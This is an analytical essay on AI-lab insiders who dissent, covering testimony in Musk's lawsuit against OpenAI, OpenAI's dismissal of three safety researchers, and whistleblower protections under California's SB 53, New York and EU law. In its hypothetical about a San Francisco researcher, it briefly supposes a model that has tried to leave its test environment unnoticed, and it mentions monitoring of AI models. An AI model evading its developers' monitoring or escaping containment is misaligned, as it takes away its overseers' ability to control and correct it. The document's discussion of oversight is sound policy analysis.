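The brief was more awkward for OpenAI staff than for Google staff. OpenAI had made a deal with the Pentagon hours after Anthropic's talks collapsed, and seemed to have accepted terms that Anthropic had rejected. An OpenAI employee who defended Anthropic was helping a competitor return to a market that OpenAI had just entered. Google had a financial reason to want Anthropic to survive, since Anthropic's disclosure statement to the court named Google as an affiliate, but Google also wanted military contracts.

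Nearly 900 Google and OpenAI employees signed a separate open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", according to Nolan. They urged their own leaders to refuse any government request to use their AI for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous killing, the two uses Anthropic had ruled out. This is a much clearer case of dissent than the brief, because the employees were asking their own companies to turn down business.

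The Pentagon deal also led Caitlin Kalinowski to resign from OpenAI, where she had been in charge of robotics and hardware since late 2024. She said that surveillance without a judge's oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation were lines that "deserved more deliberation than they got". Her complaint was partly about how OpenAI had made the decision, which she may have observed as a senior manager.

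In 2018, objections from Google staff contributed to the company's decision not to renew its work on Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the military. This gave staff some reason to think that internal protest could work. Google signed its Pentagon contract anyway in 2026, seven weeks after the Anthropic brief, and Alex Turner later resigned over it.

Dean's conduct shows how much easier it could be to oppose the government than to restrain an employer. Eight days after the brief, he did not take up the suggestion that he lead Turner's proposed review body for military contracts. He may have had good reasons, such as lack of time or authority, but his signature on the brief is weak evidence that he was willing to fight Google's leaders over the same uses of AI.

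### Rosie Campbell under oath

Musk's case against OpenAI reached trial in Oakland, California, in late April 2026. His lawyers called Campbell as a witness on 7 May. She had joined OpenAI in 2021 and later worked on its AGI readiness team, which studied the dangers of artificial general intelligence and how to reduce them. According to The Mendocino Voice's report from the courtroom (2026), the team worried especially that a few companies might end up controlling most of the world's advanced AI.

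Campbell testified that OpenAI had become less interested in research and more interested in products. She said people commonly discussed AGI and safety when she joined (TechCrunch, *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*). In late 2024, OpenAI told her it would dissolve her team. In the same period, it also closed the Superalignment team, where Saunders had worked. OpenAI let the staff look for other jobs in the company, but Campbell left because she saw none that would let her do the work she wanted.

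She could describe the end of her own team from direct experience, and OpenAI's records could confirm it. Her conclusion that the company would struggle to achieve its mission "without that kind of work being done" was a judgement. A company can dissolve a safety team and give its tasks to other teams, and a departing employee may not know how well that works.

Campbell also testified that Microsoft released GPT-4 in India before OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board had evaluated it. According to NeuronFeed's *Musk lawsuit puts OpenAI safety practices under legal scrutiny*, she said the model itself posed minimal risk, but the release worried her because OpenAI needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful".

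Kokotajlo and Toner had already described this episode, but Campbell added an assessment of the danger and judged it to be low. Someone who read only Saunders and Kokotajlo's letter to Newsom might have assumed that the missed review had put people in India at serious risk.

TechCrunch reported that, under cross-examination by OpenAI's lawyers, Campbell acknowledged the company had probably needed significant funding, which helped it explain why it had turned to investors. According to The Mendocino Voice, she also agreed that commercial AI products required a great deal of computing power, but said that this was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission".

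OpenAI's official mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. Its charter says the company will consider the mission fulfilled if its work helps others reach that outcome, so OpenAI could pursue it without being the first to build AGI. But the charter also says that safety and policy advocacy alone "would be insufficient" and that OpenAI must be at the cutting edge of AI. Staying at the cutting edge costs billions of dollars, so both Campbell and OpenAI's lawyers can cite the charter in their favor.

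Campbell also conceded that she thought OpenAI's approach to safety was better than xAI's. This was awkward for Musk, who had presented himself as the defender of OpenAI's original safety mission. But Campbell had worked only at OpenAI, so she was judging xAI from the outside. Her opinion also had no bearing on whether OpenAI had broken its promises to donors, since it could have done so and still been more careful than xAI.

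Campbell's concessions make her a more convincing witness because they hurt the side that called her. Someone who wanted only to damage OpenAI would have had little reason to volunteer that the India release was nearly harmless.

### Executives, directors and current staff

Musk's lawyers spent much of the trial on Altman's honesty, the subject of Markov's declaration. This time they had witnesses who had worked closely with Altman and had answered lawyers' questions under oath.

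In a recorded deposition, Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, accused Altman of "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", as quoted in Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). She also testified that Altman had told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the internal safety board. When a lawyer asked whether she believed he had been telling the truth, she said no, according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury*.

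Murati knew firsthand what Altman had told her. A court would also want to hear from the company's lawyers to establish that it was false, and it would need evidence that Altman knew it was false to establish that he had lied. Murati had also founded a competitor, Thinking Machines Lab. Even so, her account is far more useful than a general statement that Altman lacks integrity, because she identified a specific conversation that other people could confirm or deny.

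Jurors also watched parts of a recorded deposition by Natasha McCauley, who sat on OpenAI's board from 2018 until November 2023. She said the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". Some of her evidence was second-hand. For example, she said the directors had heard reports that, after the board dismissed Altman, he and Brockman phoned employees and told them there had been "an evil coup".

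Musk's lawyers asked Altman on the stand about testimony from Murati, Toner and Ilya Sutskever, Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reported. The first question on cross-examination was whether he was completely trustworthy, and he answered, "I believe so." Asked whether people he had done business with had called him deceptive and a liar, he said he had heard people say so, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Such questions may influence jurors, but a witness reveals little by vouching for himself or admitting that he has critics.

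OpenAI called current employees in its defence. Joshua Achiam, then its chief futurist, testified on 13 May about a February 2018 staff meeting of roughly 50 to 60 people, according to The American Bazaar's *Musk OpenAI lawsuit* (2026). Musk was leaving the board and talked about pursuing AGI at Tesla, his car company. Achiam, who had recently become a full-time safety researcher, told him the plan sounded reckless, and Musk called him a "jackass".

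Musk's lawyer suggested that Musk might have wanted to push Achiam out of his comfort zone. Achiam disagreed and said that Musk "was just upset that he had been challenged", as the Chinese technology site 爱范儿 reported in *那个当面把马斯克怼到破防的刺头，也离开 OpenAI 了* (2026). After that incident, colleagues gave Achiam a small golden statue of a donkey's rear end, with an inscription urging him never to stop being a jackass for safety. OpenAI's lawyer offered the statue to the judge, who declined it.

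Dozens of other people had heard what Achiam described, so lying about it would have been risky, but he was testifying for his employer. His account of the meeting does not contradict Campbell's, because he described how Musk reacted to a safety concern in 2018 and she described what OpenAI did with its safety teams six years later.

Miller (2026) reports in *OpenAI trial concludes with testimony about Musk's outburst during company-wide meeting* that other defence witnesses disputed more directly the claim that OpenAI had abandoned its safety commitments. Achiam testified that he saw his job, thinking about the wider effects of AI, as his "best attempt to have us fulfill the mission of OpenAI", according to Lopatto's (2026) live blog. Current staff like him know more about recent safety work than someone who left in 2024, but they depend on OpenAI for their pay.

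### A verdict about timing

On 18 May the nine jurors took about two hours to decide that Musk had missed the three-year deadline for bringing his claims. Their verdict was only advisory, but Judge Gonzalez Rogers agreed with it and dismissed the claims (Sharon Goldman, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). She said there was so much evidence for the jury's finding that she had been ready to dismiss the case on the spot. Musk plans to appeal, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026).

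The court therefore never ruled on whether OpenAI had betrayed its founding mission. It also never had to decide whether Campbell's account of the safety teams was fair or whether Altman had misled Murati.

The insiders' testimony had little to do with the question that decided the case, which was whether Musk had sued too late. The answer depended on what he knew or should have known more than three years before he sued, while most of Campbell's evidence concerned events between 2022 and 2024. Musk could have lost on that question even if every former employee had told the truth.

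OpenAI won, but that does not show that the jury rejected the former employees' testimony. Musk's supporters cannot treat the testimony as proven either. It was given under oath and opposing lawyers had a chance to challenge it, unlike most statements by dissenting insiders.

### The appeal to the attorneys general

Some of the former employees had already appealed to state attorneys general, who could act whether or not Musk won. Attorneys general oversee charities on the public's behalf and can enforce a nonprofit's duties when private people often cannot. Gonzalez Rogers had ruled in March 2025 that Musk had no standing to sue over alleged self-dealing by OpenAI's directors, partly because California's attorney general had not authorised him to. The attorney general formally refused authorisation the following month, according to OpenAI's *Statement of Recent Decision* (2025), filed with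 the court.

On 23 April 2025, twelve days after the amicus brief, more than 30 people and organisations wrote to Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, and Kathy Jennings, Delaware's. Sharon Goldman (2025) reported in *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG* that OpenAI needed both officials' approval for its plan. She counted nine former OpenAI employees among the signatories, though the published list shows ten. Five of these former employees, including Hilton and Kokotajlo, had also signed the brief. The other signatories included the economists Oliver Hart and Joseph Stiglitz, and Margaret Mitchell, who had testified beside Saunders.

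The letter Not For Private Gain (2025) based its argument on OpenAI's own documents. The nonprofit's articles of incorporation commit it to ensuring that AGI benefits humanity, and its directors have a legal duty to pursue that purpose. The two attorneys general could enforce this duty. If control passed to a public benefit corporation, only shareholders could sue its directors for neglecting the public purpose, and most shareholders want higher returns.

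The signatories also quoted Altman's own words to argue against the company. In 2023 he had told Congress that OpenAI's unusual structure "ensures it remains focused on [its] long-term mission", and he had listed control by the nonprofit first among its safeguards. The signatories reasonably asked what had changed by September 2024 to turn those safeguards into obstacles, a question that required no inside knowledge.

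OpenAI's main reason for the change was that investors and recruits wanted ordinary shares. The signatories replied that OpenAI had chosen its structure knowing that it would make competition harder, and that raising more money would serve the mission only if the world would be better off with OpenAI building AGI first. They doubted that it would be, citing rushed safety tests, the exit agreements and a broken promise to give 20% of the company's computing power to a safety team. Most of their evidence came from press reports. A judge might have treated these as hearsay, but an attorney general can use them as a reason to demand the company's files.

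The former employees also argued that no price could make up for the nonprofit's loss of control. At trial a year later, one of OpenAI's lawyers gave the company's answer while questioning David Schizer, an expert on nonprofits whom Musk's side had paid at least $300,000. The lawyer pointed out that the nonprofit's stake was by then worth about $200 billion, and asked which part of its mission it could not afford. That much money could pay for a great deal of safety research, but it would not necessarily give the nonprofit the power to stop OpenAI from releasing a dangerous model, which was what the former employees wanted it to keep.

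That power had already proved weaker in practice than on paper. In November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman, but he returned within days and several of the directors lost their seats. The signatories seem to have recognised this weakness, because they asked for more than the existing arrangement. They wanted most directors to have no financial interest in the business and the board to have its own staff, budget and expertise.

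OpenAI replied that its nonprofit would become stronger, and again mentioned that some of the former employees worked at Anthropic. The organisers told Goldman that none of the letter's signatories from OpenAI worked there. The remark had been accurate about the amicus brief, because of Markov, but OpenAI had apparently reused it without checking the new signatories.

On 5 May 2025, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. It completed a revised restructuring that October, after both attorneys general agreed not to oppose it in return for conditions on safety and the nonprofit's powers. Fortune's coverage of the trial, however, still described the nonprofit board as no longer having sole control.

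The change of plan was not due to the former employees alone. Delaware was already investigating months before their letter, and a coalition of California nonprofits, foundations and labour groups had asked Bonta to step in two weeks before it. OpenAI said it had decided after talking to civic leaders and to both attorneys general's offices. The letter probably helped by giving those offices a detailed legal argument and a list of questions for the company, but they might well have reached the same result without it.

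## Dismissals and legal protection since 2024

Most of the insiders who testified or signed briefs had left their labs voluntarily, but OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang on or shortly before 1 October 2026, saying that they had mishandled sensitive information. The three say the company punished them for putting safety first. Whichever account is right, American law probably did not protect the conversations in dispute, because it mainly covers what employees tell the government or their own managers.

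### Who the three were and when OpenAI dismissed them

Korbak and Balesni had both worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Forlini (2026) reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the testing organisation that OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently, and that Wang was a program manager on the safety team. According to the three employees' letter, Wang had also coined the term "pacing", which the July staff statement used.

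OpenAI had just promised to give outsiders more access. On 12 September Altman called it "a great idea" to give independent evaluators the kind of access that employees have. About two weeks later Greg Brockman signed a White House accord in which AI companies agreed to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. OpenAI dismissed the three two days after that, according to Koch (2026) in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, a commentary written with Amber Scorah and former Google DeepMind researcher Alex Turner.

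Koch and his co-authors, who support AI whistleblowers, treat this sequence as proof that the promises were insincere. It does look bad for OpenAI, but a company can want outside evaluators and still dismiss someone who gives them material without permission.

### OpenAI's account

OpenAI first told the *Wall Street Journal* that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". Some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026).

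The company replied publicly to the three on 9 October but added little detail. It said that a "thorough investigation" had found violations of clear policies (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers*, 2026) and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It told NPR that the three had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group.

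More specific allegations emerged later in October. Free Press Journal reported in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) that OpenAI suspected the three of leaking model designs to an outside expert over the encrypted messaging service Signal. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that the company had checked their personal phones and found disappearing messages turned on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research.

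OpenAI had let Redwood and METR examine internal records about the Hugging Face break-in, so talking to Redwood's staff was not necessarily forbidden. Whether the three did anything forbidden depends on what they told Greenblatt and whether the company had approved it. The disappearing messages do not settle this, because someone hiding a leak would use the setting, but so would many people who are simply careful about security. The setting also deletes messages that could have cleared the three.

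OpenAI has not said which policy each person broke, when they broke it, or what information was involved. It may have good reasons, such as the employees' privacy or the risk of a lawsuit. Still, it could probably name the policy and the general type of information without revealing a secret.

OpenAI also gave NPR an internal memo in which an unnamed research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." A company that did so would also have reason to deny it. The useful evidence would be OpenAI's investigation file and a record of how it treated other employees who broke the same rules.

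### The employees' account

On 8 October the three published a four-page letter to OpenAI's safety leadership. They denied acting outside their jobs and denied giving The Information the material for a September article about concerns over monitoring OpenAI's Astra model. Each also described the reason OpenAI had given them.

| Employee | Reason OpenAI gave, by the employee's account | Employee's reply | What remains unexplained |
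|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | How he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job | Which communication OpenAI objected to |
| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations | He never shared the company's intellectual property | What he did share, and who had approved it |
| Wang | She accessed an executive's email | She still had access from earlier recruiting work and had asked IT to remove it | Why OpenAI considered this serious enough for dismissal |

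Korbak says OpenAI told him its reason only verbally. He says the company's head of safety told him in a meeting that the company no longer trusted him, and that a guard then took his badge and walked him out. He is a good source for what the head of safety said because he was there, and the head of safety could confirm or deny it.

According to Koch, Wang says she opened an executive's email by accident and reported it within minutes. This admission hurts her case. OpenAI's IT records should show whether she had asked for her access to end and how quickly she reported the mistake.

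Balesni's denial is harder to assess. According to the letter, he took care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them, so he did share materials, and he may have had to judge which details were sensitive. He and OpenAI could sincerely disagree about whether what remained was confidential. He had been working with other companies on a commitment to keep AI systems' reasoning open to monitoring, which would have been hard to do without telling outsiders something.

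None of the three could know firsthand why OpenAI's leaders decided to dismiss them. Balesni calls the stated reasons a pretext and invited the company to put any specific concerns in writing. Both sides may be partly right, since an employer can discover a real breach and punish it unusually harshly because the employee has been a nuisance.

The three feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end METR's work or restrict its access. OpenAI did not end the work, and in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in mid-November, it announced agreements with METR and three other outside assessors. The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays, so some worry about restrictions remains.

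### The letter from House Democrats

Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, reacted to the first reports by writing that OpenAI seemed to be "firing whistleblowers". At the time, nobody outside the company knew what the three employees had shared or with whom.

Representative Casar was already in a dispute with OpenAI over disclosure. On 10 August he had led dozens of members of Congress in asking OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent security lapses. Both companies sent some, but not enough to satisfy him, according to his *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026).

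On 29 October Casar and nineteen other House Democrats sent Altman eleven sets of questions about the dismissals and asked for answers by 13 November. They wanted to know what the three had shared, with whom, and why OpenAI considered that grounds for dismissal. They also asked whether the company had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups or oversight bodies. Specific answers would fill most of the gaps in OpenAI's account.

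The lawmakers also complained that OpenAI's August reply left out warnings that two employees had given executives before the Hugging Face break-in. This is a good reason to ask narrow questions, since a company can answer a broad one truthfully and still omit the most awkward facts.

Neither OpenAI nor Casar appears to have published a reply, so it is unclear whether the company met the deadline. A letter from individual members of Congress has no legal force, unlike a committee's subpoena, so OpenAI could decline to answer without penalty. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, did have subpoena power. He had subpoenaed OpenAI at about the time of the dismissals, but for an inquiry into cybersecurity, not employment.

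The House Democrats also asked Altman to promise not to dismiss whistleblowers who share safety information, and to keep a pause on OpenAI's most capable models until independent oversight was in place. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, OpenAI dated its pause from 20 September to 1 October. If the lawmakers meant that pause, it had ended four weeks before they wrote.

### Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal in 2024

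OpenAI had dismissed another safety researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner of the Superalignment team, in a similar dispute in April 2024. He was the colleague whose dismissal Saunders and Kokotajlo mentioned in their letter to Newsom. In a podcast interview that June, Aschenbrenner said that he had received a warning after sending the board a memo about weak security, and that OpenAI later dismissed him for sharing a safety planning document with three outside researchers. He said he had removed anything sensitive first. OpenAI has denied that the concerns he raised internally led to his dismissal.

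Zvi described the dismissal as having happened this way "at least according to Leopold", and the same caution applies to Balesni's very similar account. Aschenbrenner said more specifically that OpenAI had objected to a passage about when it was planning for AGI to arrive, so readers can at least judge whether that sounds like a serious secret.

Two such disputes in two and a half years suggest that confidentiality rules are a particular risk for safety staff, whose work often involves outside researchers. They do not show that OpenAI enforces the rules more harshly against safety staff than against, say, an engineer who leaks a product plan. Checking that would require a list of everyone the company has dismissed for leaks.

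### California's SB 53 and the older state law

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, protects some employees of frontier developers. The law defines frontier developers as companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. It covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of "critical safety incidents", so an engineer on a product team who notices a danger may not qualify. It does not cover contractors, although SB 1047 would have.

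To be protected under SB 53, a covered employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the company has broken the law's requirements or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public because of a "catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. In that incident, a model must give expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape its developer's or user's control. A company could break the law by, for example, ignoring the safety framework that SB 53 makes large developers publish and follow.

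SB 53 protects reports to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate or correct the problem. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue, ask for an injunction and recover legal fees. Once the employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing" evidence, a demanding standard, that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

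An older law, section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, covers employees in any job or industry. It protects reports to government agencies and testimony before a public body holding a hearing or inquiry. But the employee must reasonably believe that the information reveals a violation of a law or regulation, not just a danger.

Neither law covers a private conversation with an outside safety group. Nolan reported that Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, said he knew of no law protecting such a disclosure and that there probably shouldn't be one. Bullock did not take a position on whether OpenAI was right to dismiss the three employees.

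The three might have a stronger case if they had also warned managers about a danger that SB 53 covers. Balesni says he worked with OpenAI's executives and board on keeping models monitorable. If he told them that a lack of monitoring created a catastrophic risk, and a court found that this warning contributed to his dismissal, OpenAI would have to meet the "clear and convincing" standard. His conversations with outsiders would still be unprotected, and the company could use them to meet that standard.

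### Federal, New York and European rules

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with colleagues from both parties. The bill would protect current and former employees and contractors across the AI industry who report violations of federal law or a company's failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. It would cover reports to recipients including federal regulators, the US attorney general and any member of Congress. Employees who suffered retaliation could complain to the Department of Labor, and later sue for reinstatement and double back pay.

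The bill would cover dangers that break no law, the gap that the Right to Warn signatories described. Neither chamber appears to have passed it by December 2026.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, will require large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents from 1 January 2027. An early version would have protected staff who flag risks, but the enacted law does not. New York employees instead rely on section 740 of the state's Labor Law, which is broader than California's rules in two ways. It covers any substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if no one has broken the law, and it lists individual members of a state legislature among the people an employee may tell.

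EU whistleblower protection has covered reports of AI Act breaches since 2 August 2026. The European Commission's AI Office runs an anonymous online reporting tool. The EU's whistleblower directive also protects some public disclosures, for instance if the authorities failed to act on a report or if the danger is imminent. Employees enforce these rights through the courts of EU countries, so a researcher in San Francisco could use the Commission's tool but would struggle to use EU law to challenge a dismissal in California.

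| Law | Report to a regulator | Testimony to a legislature | Court brief | Open letter | Talk with an outside evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Yes, to the attorney general or a federal authority | Not to a state legislature | No | No | No |
| California Labor Code 1102.5 | Yes, about a violation of law | Yes, about a violation of law | Unclear | No | No |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (not in force) | Yes | Yes, to Congress | Unclear | No | No |
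| New York RAISE Act | No | No | No | No | No |
| New York Labor Law 740 | Yes | Yes, and private reports to a member | Probably, because courts count as public bodies | No | No |
| EU AI Act and whistleblower directive | Yes | Only if it meets the rules for public disclosure | Only if it meets the rules for public disclosure | Sometimes, under the same rules | No, unless the evaluator runs the company's reporting channel |

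The table covers people who disclose inside information. An employee who signs a letter supporting a bill without revealing anything confidential is better protected in California, where employers may not control their staff's political activities. That rule may have helped the 37 people who backed SB 1047 against their employers' wishes, but it would not help someone who attached an internal test report to the letter.

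### A researcher who wants to tell a state senator

Suppose a researcher at a frontier lab in San Francisco believes the company is testing a new model without adequate monitoring. She still works there and wants to tell a California state senator.

Whether SB 53 covers the employee depends first on her job. It probably does if she assesses dangerous capabilities. It probably does not if she improves the model's coding skills and learned about the monitoring from a colleague at lunch.

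She would then have to explain how the gap in monitoring could lead to a catastrophe, not just say that the monitoring is poor. For example, the model may have already tried to leave its test environment, and nobody would notice a successful attempt. If the lab's published framework promises continuous monitoring during tests and the lab has turned it off, it may be easier to report a violation of SB 53, because she would not have to show that a catastrophe is likely.

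SB 53 does not include state legislators among its protected recipients. If a lab dismisses an employee for emailing a state senator, SB 53 gives her no claim based on that email. She would be protected if she sent the same email to the attorney general.

California Labor Code section 1102.5 might protect an employee who testifies about a violation of law at a senator's committee hearing. A private meeting with the senator is riskier, because it is unclear whether one senator counts as a government agency or a public body conducting an inquiry. If the lab has broken no law, the section does not protect the employee even at the hearing.

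An employee at an AI lab's New York office would be protected if she told a state senator about a substantial and specific danger, even if the lab had not broken the law. She would normally have to make a good-faith effort to tell her supervisor first, unless, for example, the danger was imminent or a cover-up was likely. The proposed federal law would protect her if she told a US senator, but it does not list state senators among the permitted recipients.

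The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act shields an employee who reveals a trade secret in confidence to a government official, including a state official, or to a lawyer, solely to report a suspected violation of law. The Act stops the lab from suing her under trade secret law, but not from dismissing her. It also would not cover model designs that a senator did not need in order to understand the suspected violation.

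In California, the safest course for a lab employee with concerns about a model is probably to see a lawyer, report to the attorney general and use the lab's anonymous internal channel, which SB 53 requires large developers to provide. A senator could then invite her to a hearing. This would take time, and the model might be finished before anyone acted. Without her testimony, the senator might learn very little, because the yearly summaries of whistleblower reports that the attorney general must send legislators from 2027 will be anonymised and aggregated.

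Even a strong legal claim would help an employee only after she had been dismissed. She might win her job back a year or two later, but the test she was worried about would be long over by then.

### Secrecy and the evidence lawmakers need

Labs have good reasons to guard some information. A detailed description of a model's design could save a competitor months of work, and a description of its monitoring could help an intruder avoid detection. Insiders also pose a threat. Free Press Journal reported that police arrested an OpenAI engineer for allegedly bugging an executive meeting room.

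OpenAI defended the dismissals by saying it could not do its work "without a high degree of trust". If each employee decides alone what is safe to share, one misjudgement can release something that nobody can take back. Outside evaluation could also suffer, because a lab will hesitate to admit evaluators if its staff send them material in private chats. These arguments are strongest when the recipient is a journalist or a private group, who may have neither secure systems nor a legal duty to keep the material confidential.

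The opposing argument is that lawmakers depend on the same employees for evidence. The Right to Warn signatories, quoted in South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*, said that while government oversight of AI companies was lacking, staff were "among the few people who can hold them accountable to the public". Wang thought her former colleagues would conclude that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside groups could be next.

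A few dismissals could make lawmakers much less likely to hear about a danger at a lab, because other employees may become afraid to speak. Suppose five people know that a lab has stopped monitoring a dangerous test, and each independently has a 20% chance of telling a lawmaker. The chance that the lawmaker hears about it is 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67%. If fear of dismissal cuts each person's chance to 4%, the lawmaker's chance of hearing falls to 1 − 0.96^5, or about 18%, and the lawmaker would not know that anything had changed.

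Even if OpenAI treated the three fairly, employees who cannot tell what their colleagues did wrong may be too afraid to talk to outsiders at all, even when the rules allow it. OpenAI could reduce this fear, with little risk to its secrets, by publishing examples of what its staff may tell evaluators, regulators and legislators.

Confidential reporting to public officials puts fewer secrets at risk than public disclosure does, and California already protects reports to the attorney general. Legislators could extend SB 53 to cover confidential reports to a designated committee and its staff, and to protect every employee of a frontier developer, not only safety staff. The researcher in San Francisco could then tell a state senator on that committee what she had seen without making the lab's designs public.

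## How representative and how independent the dissenters are

Legislators and judges have heard from fewer dissenting insiders than the number of letters and hearings suggests. Only 20 different people appear as named signatories or former insiders across the Right to Warn letter, Saunders and Kokotajlo's SB 1047 letter, the Senate and New York hearings, and the 2025 amicus brief against OpenAI. Most came from OpenAI, and all but one had left their lab.

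### The twenty people

| Person | Lab | Where they spoke |
|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | OpenAI | Right to Warn, SB 1047 letter, New York, brief |
| William Saunders | OpenAI | Right to Warn, SB 1047 letter, Senate, brief |
| Jacob Hilton | OpenAI | Right to Warn, brief |
| Carroll Wainwright | OpenAI | Right to Warn, brief |
| Daniel Ziegler | OpenAI | Right to Warn |
| Ramana Kumar | Google DeepMind | Right to Warn |
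| Neel Nanda | Google DeepMind | Right to Warn |
| Helen Toner | OpenAI (board) | Senate |
| Margaret Mitchell | Google | Senate |
| David Evan Harris | Meta | Senate |
| Jacob Coxon | OpenAI and Anthropic | New York |
| Alex Turner | Google DeepMind | New York |
| Steven Adler, Rosie Campbell, Neil Chowdhury, Gretchen Krueger, Todor Markov, Richard Ngo, Girish Sastry, Jeffrey Wu | OpenAI | Brief |

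The five lists contain 28 names but only 20 different people, because Kokotajlo and Saunders each appear four times, and Hilton and Wainwright twice each. *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* also has six anonymous signatories. They could bring the total to 26, though some of them may have spoken later under their own names and so already be counted.

Fourteen of the 20 (70%) were former OpenAI employees. That is weak evidence that OpenAI is worse run than its rivals, because the brief concerned a lawsuit against OpenAI and so attracted its former staff. Half of the 12 people who took part in the letters and hearings were former OpenAI employees. Only Coxon and Nanda had left Anthropic, and only Harris had left Meta, which is too few to show much about how common dissent is at either company.

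Many of the dissenters worked on safety or policy. Sharon Goldman reported that most of Markov's eleven co-signatories on the brief had titles related to AI safety, alignment research or policy. With Turner, Mitchell and Harris, who did similar work elsewhere, that makes at least nine of the 20, and the real share is probably well over half. Coxon was an exception, since he worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. Safety staff are the most likely to know about a skipped test, but they also spend their days looking for failures, which may give them a gloomier view of a lab than its product teams have.

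Nanda was the only one of the 20 still working at the lab listed beside his name, and he had said he had no warning to give about that lab. The SB 1047 staff statement of September 2024 is a better source on current employees, because at least 37 of its 113 signatories worked at companies that opposed the bill. The table omits that statement because its signatories would outnumber everyone else in the table by more than five to one.

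The dissenters also shared helpers. Lawrence Lessig, who filed the former employees' request in the Musk case, had publicly supported SB 1047 the previous year, Axios reported. After the bill was vetoed, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action offered journalists interviews with Saunders, Jeffrey Wu and Cullen O'Keefe, another former OpenAI employee, through a single contact. Wu signed the brief the following April. The dissenters' statements are therefore less independent of one another than they may look, though none of this is improper, since people who want to influence a law need lawyers and press officers.

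### What their colleagues' silence can mean

Very few current OpenAI employees signed the two statements of 2024 that challenged their company.

| What current OpenAI staff signed | Signatories | Employees | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand for Altman's return, November 2023 | More than 700 | About 770 | Over 90% |
| Right to Warn letter, June 2024 | 4 | More than 770 | About 0.5% at most |
| SB 1047 statement, September 2024 | 15 | More than 770 | About 2% at most |
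| Pacing the Frontier, July 2026 | 350 | About 10,500 | 3.3% |

OpenAI was growing fast, so the true shares for 2024 are lower than the table's upper limits. At Meta, three people out of a workforce of roughly 70,000 signed the SB 1047 statement, but almost none of that workforce worked on frontier models.

The 98% or more of OpenAI's staff who did not join the dissenters may not all have disagreed with them. Some did disagree, including Joshua Achiam, who publicly criticized the Right to Warn letter. Others may never have seen the letter, and the rest could have had at least three other reasons to keep quiet.

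Fear is one reason employees may not dissent publicly. The Right to Warn signatories wrote that some of them "reasonably fear various forms of retaliation", and the researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in 2026 said publicly that safety staff would now be afraid to raise concerns, according to CBS News. Many people withheld their names even when their employers agreed with them. On the day *Pacing the Frontier* appeared, 267 of its 1,134 signatories, nearly a quarter, were anonymous, according to a copy of the list preserved by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026). Yet Anthropic's chief executive had signed the statement, and OpenAI soon endorsed it. Some of the anonymous signatories may have feared strangers on the internet more than their managers, but many more people would probably hide their names when contradicting their company.

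Money is another reason a count of dissenters can miss employees who share their worries. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that Coxon gave up his Anthropic equity by leaving, and press accounts said it would have vested two months later. A colleague with the same worries but less resolve would have waited the two months, and anyone counting dissenters during that time would have assumed the colleague was content.

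Employees may also have nothing to report. In the *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers on SB1047*, Saunders and Kokotajlo argued that if a developer does something seriously unsafe, "the employees at the lab will be the first to know". That is true of the few who run the test or guard the servers, but a recruiter or an account manager would learn of it later, if at all. People in both kinds of job appear on the Pacing the Frontier list, so a signature doesn't prove inside knowledge either.

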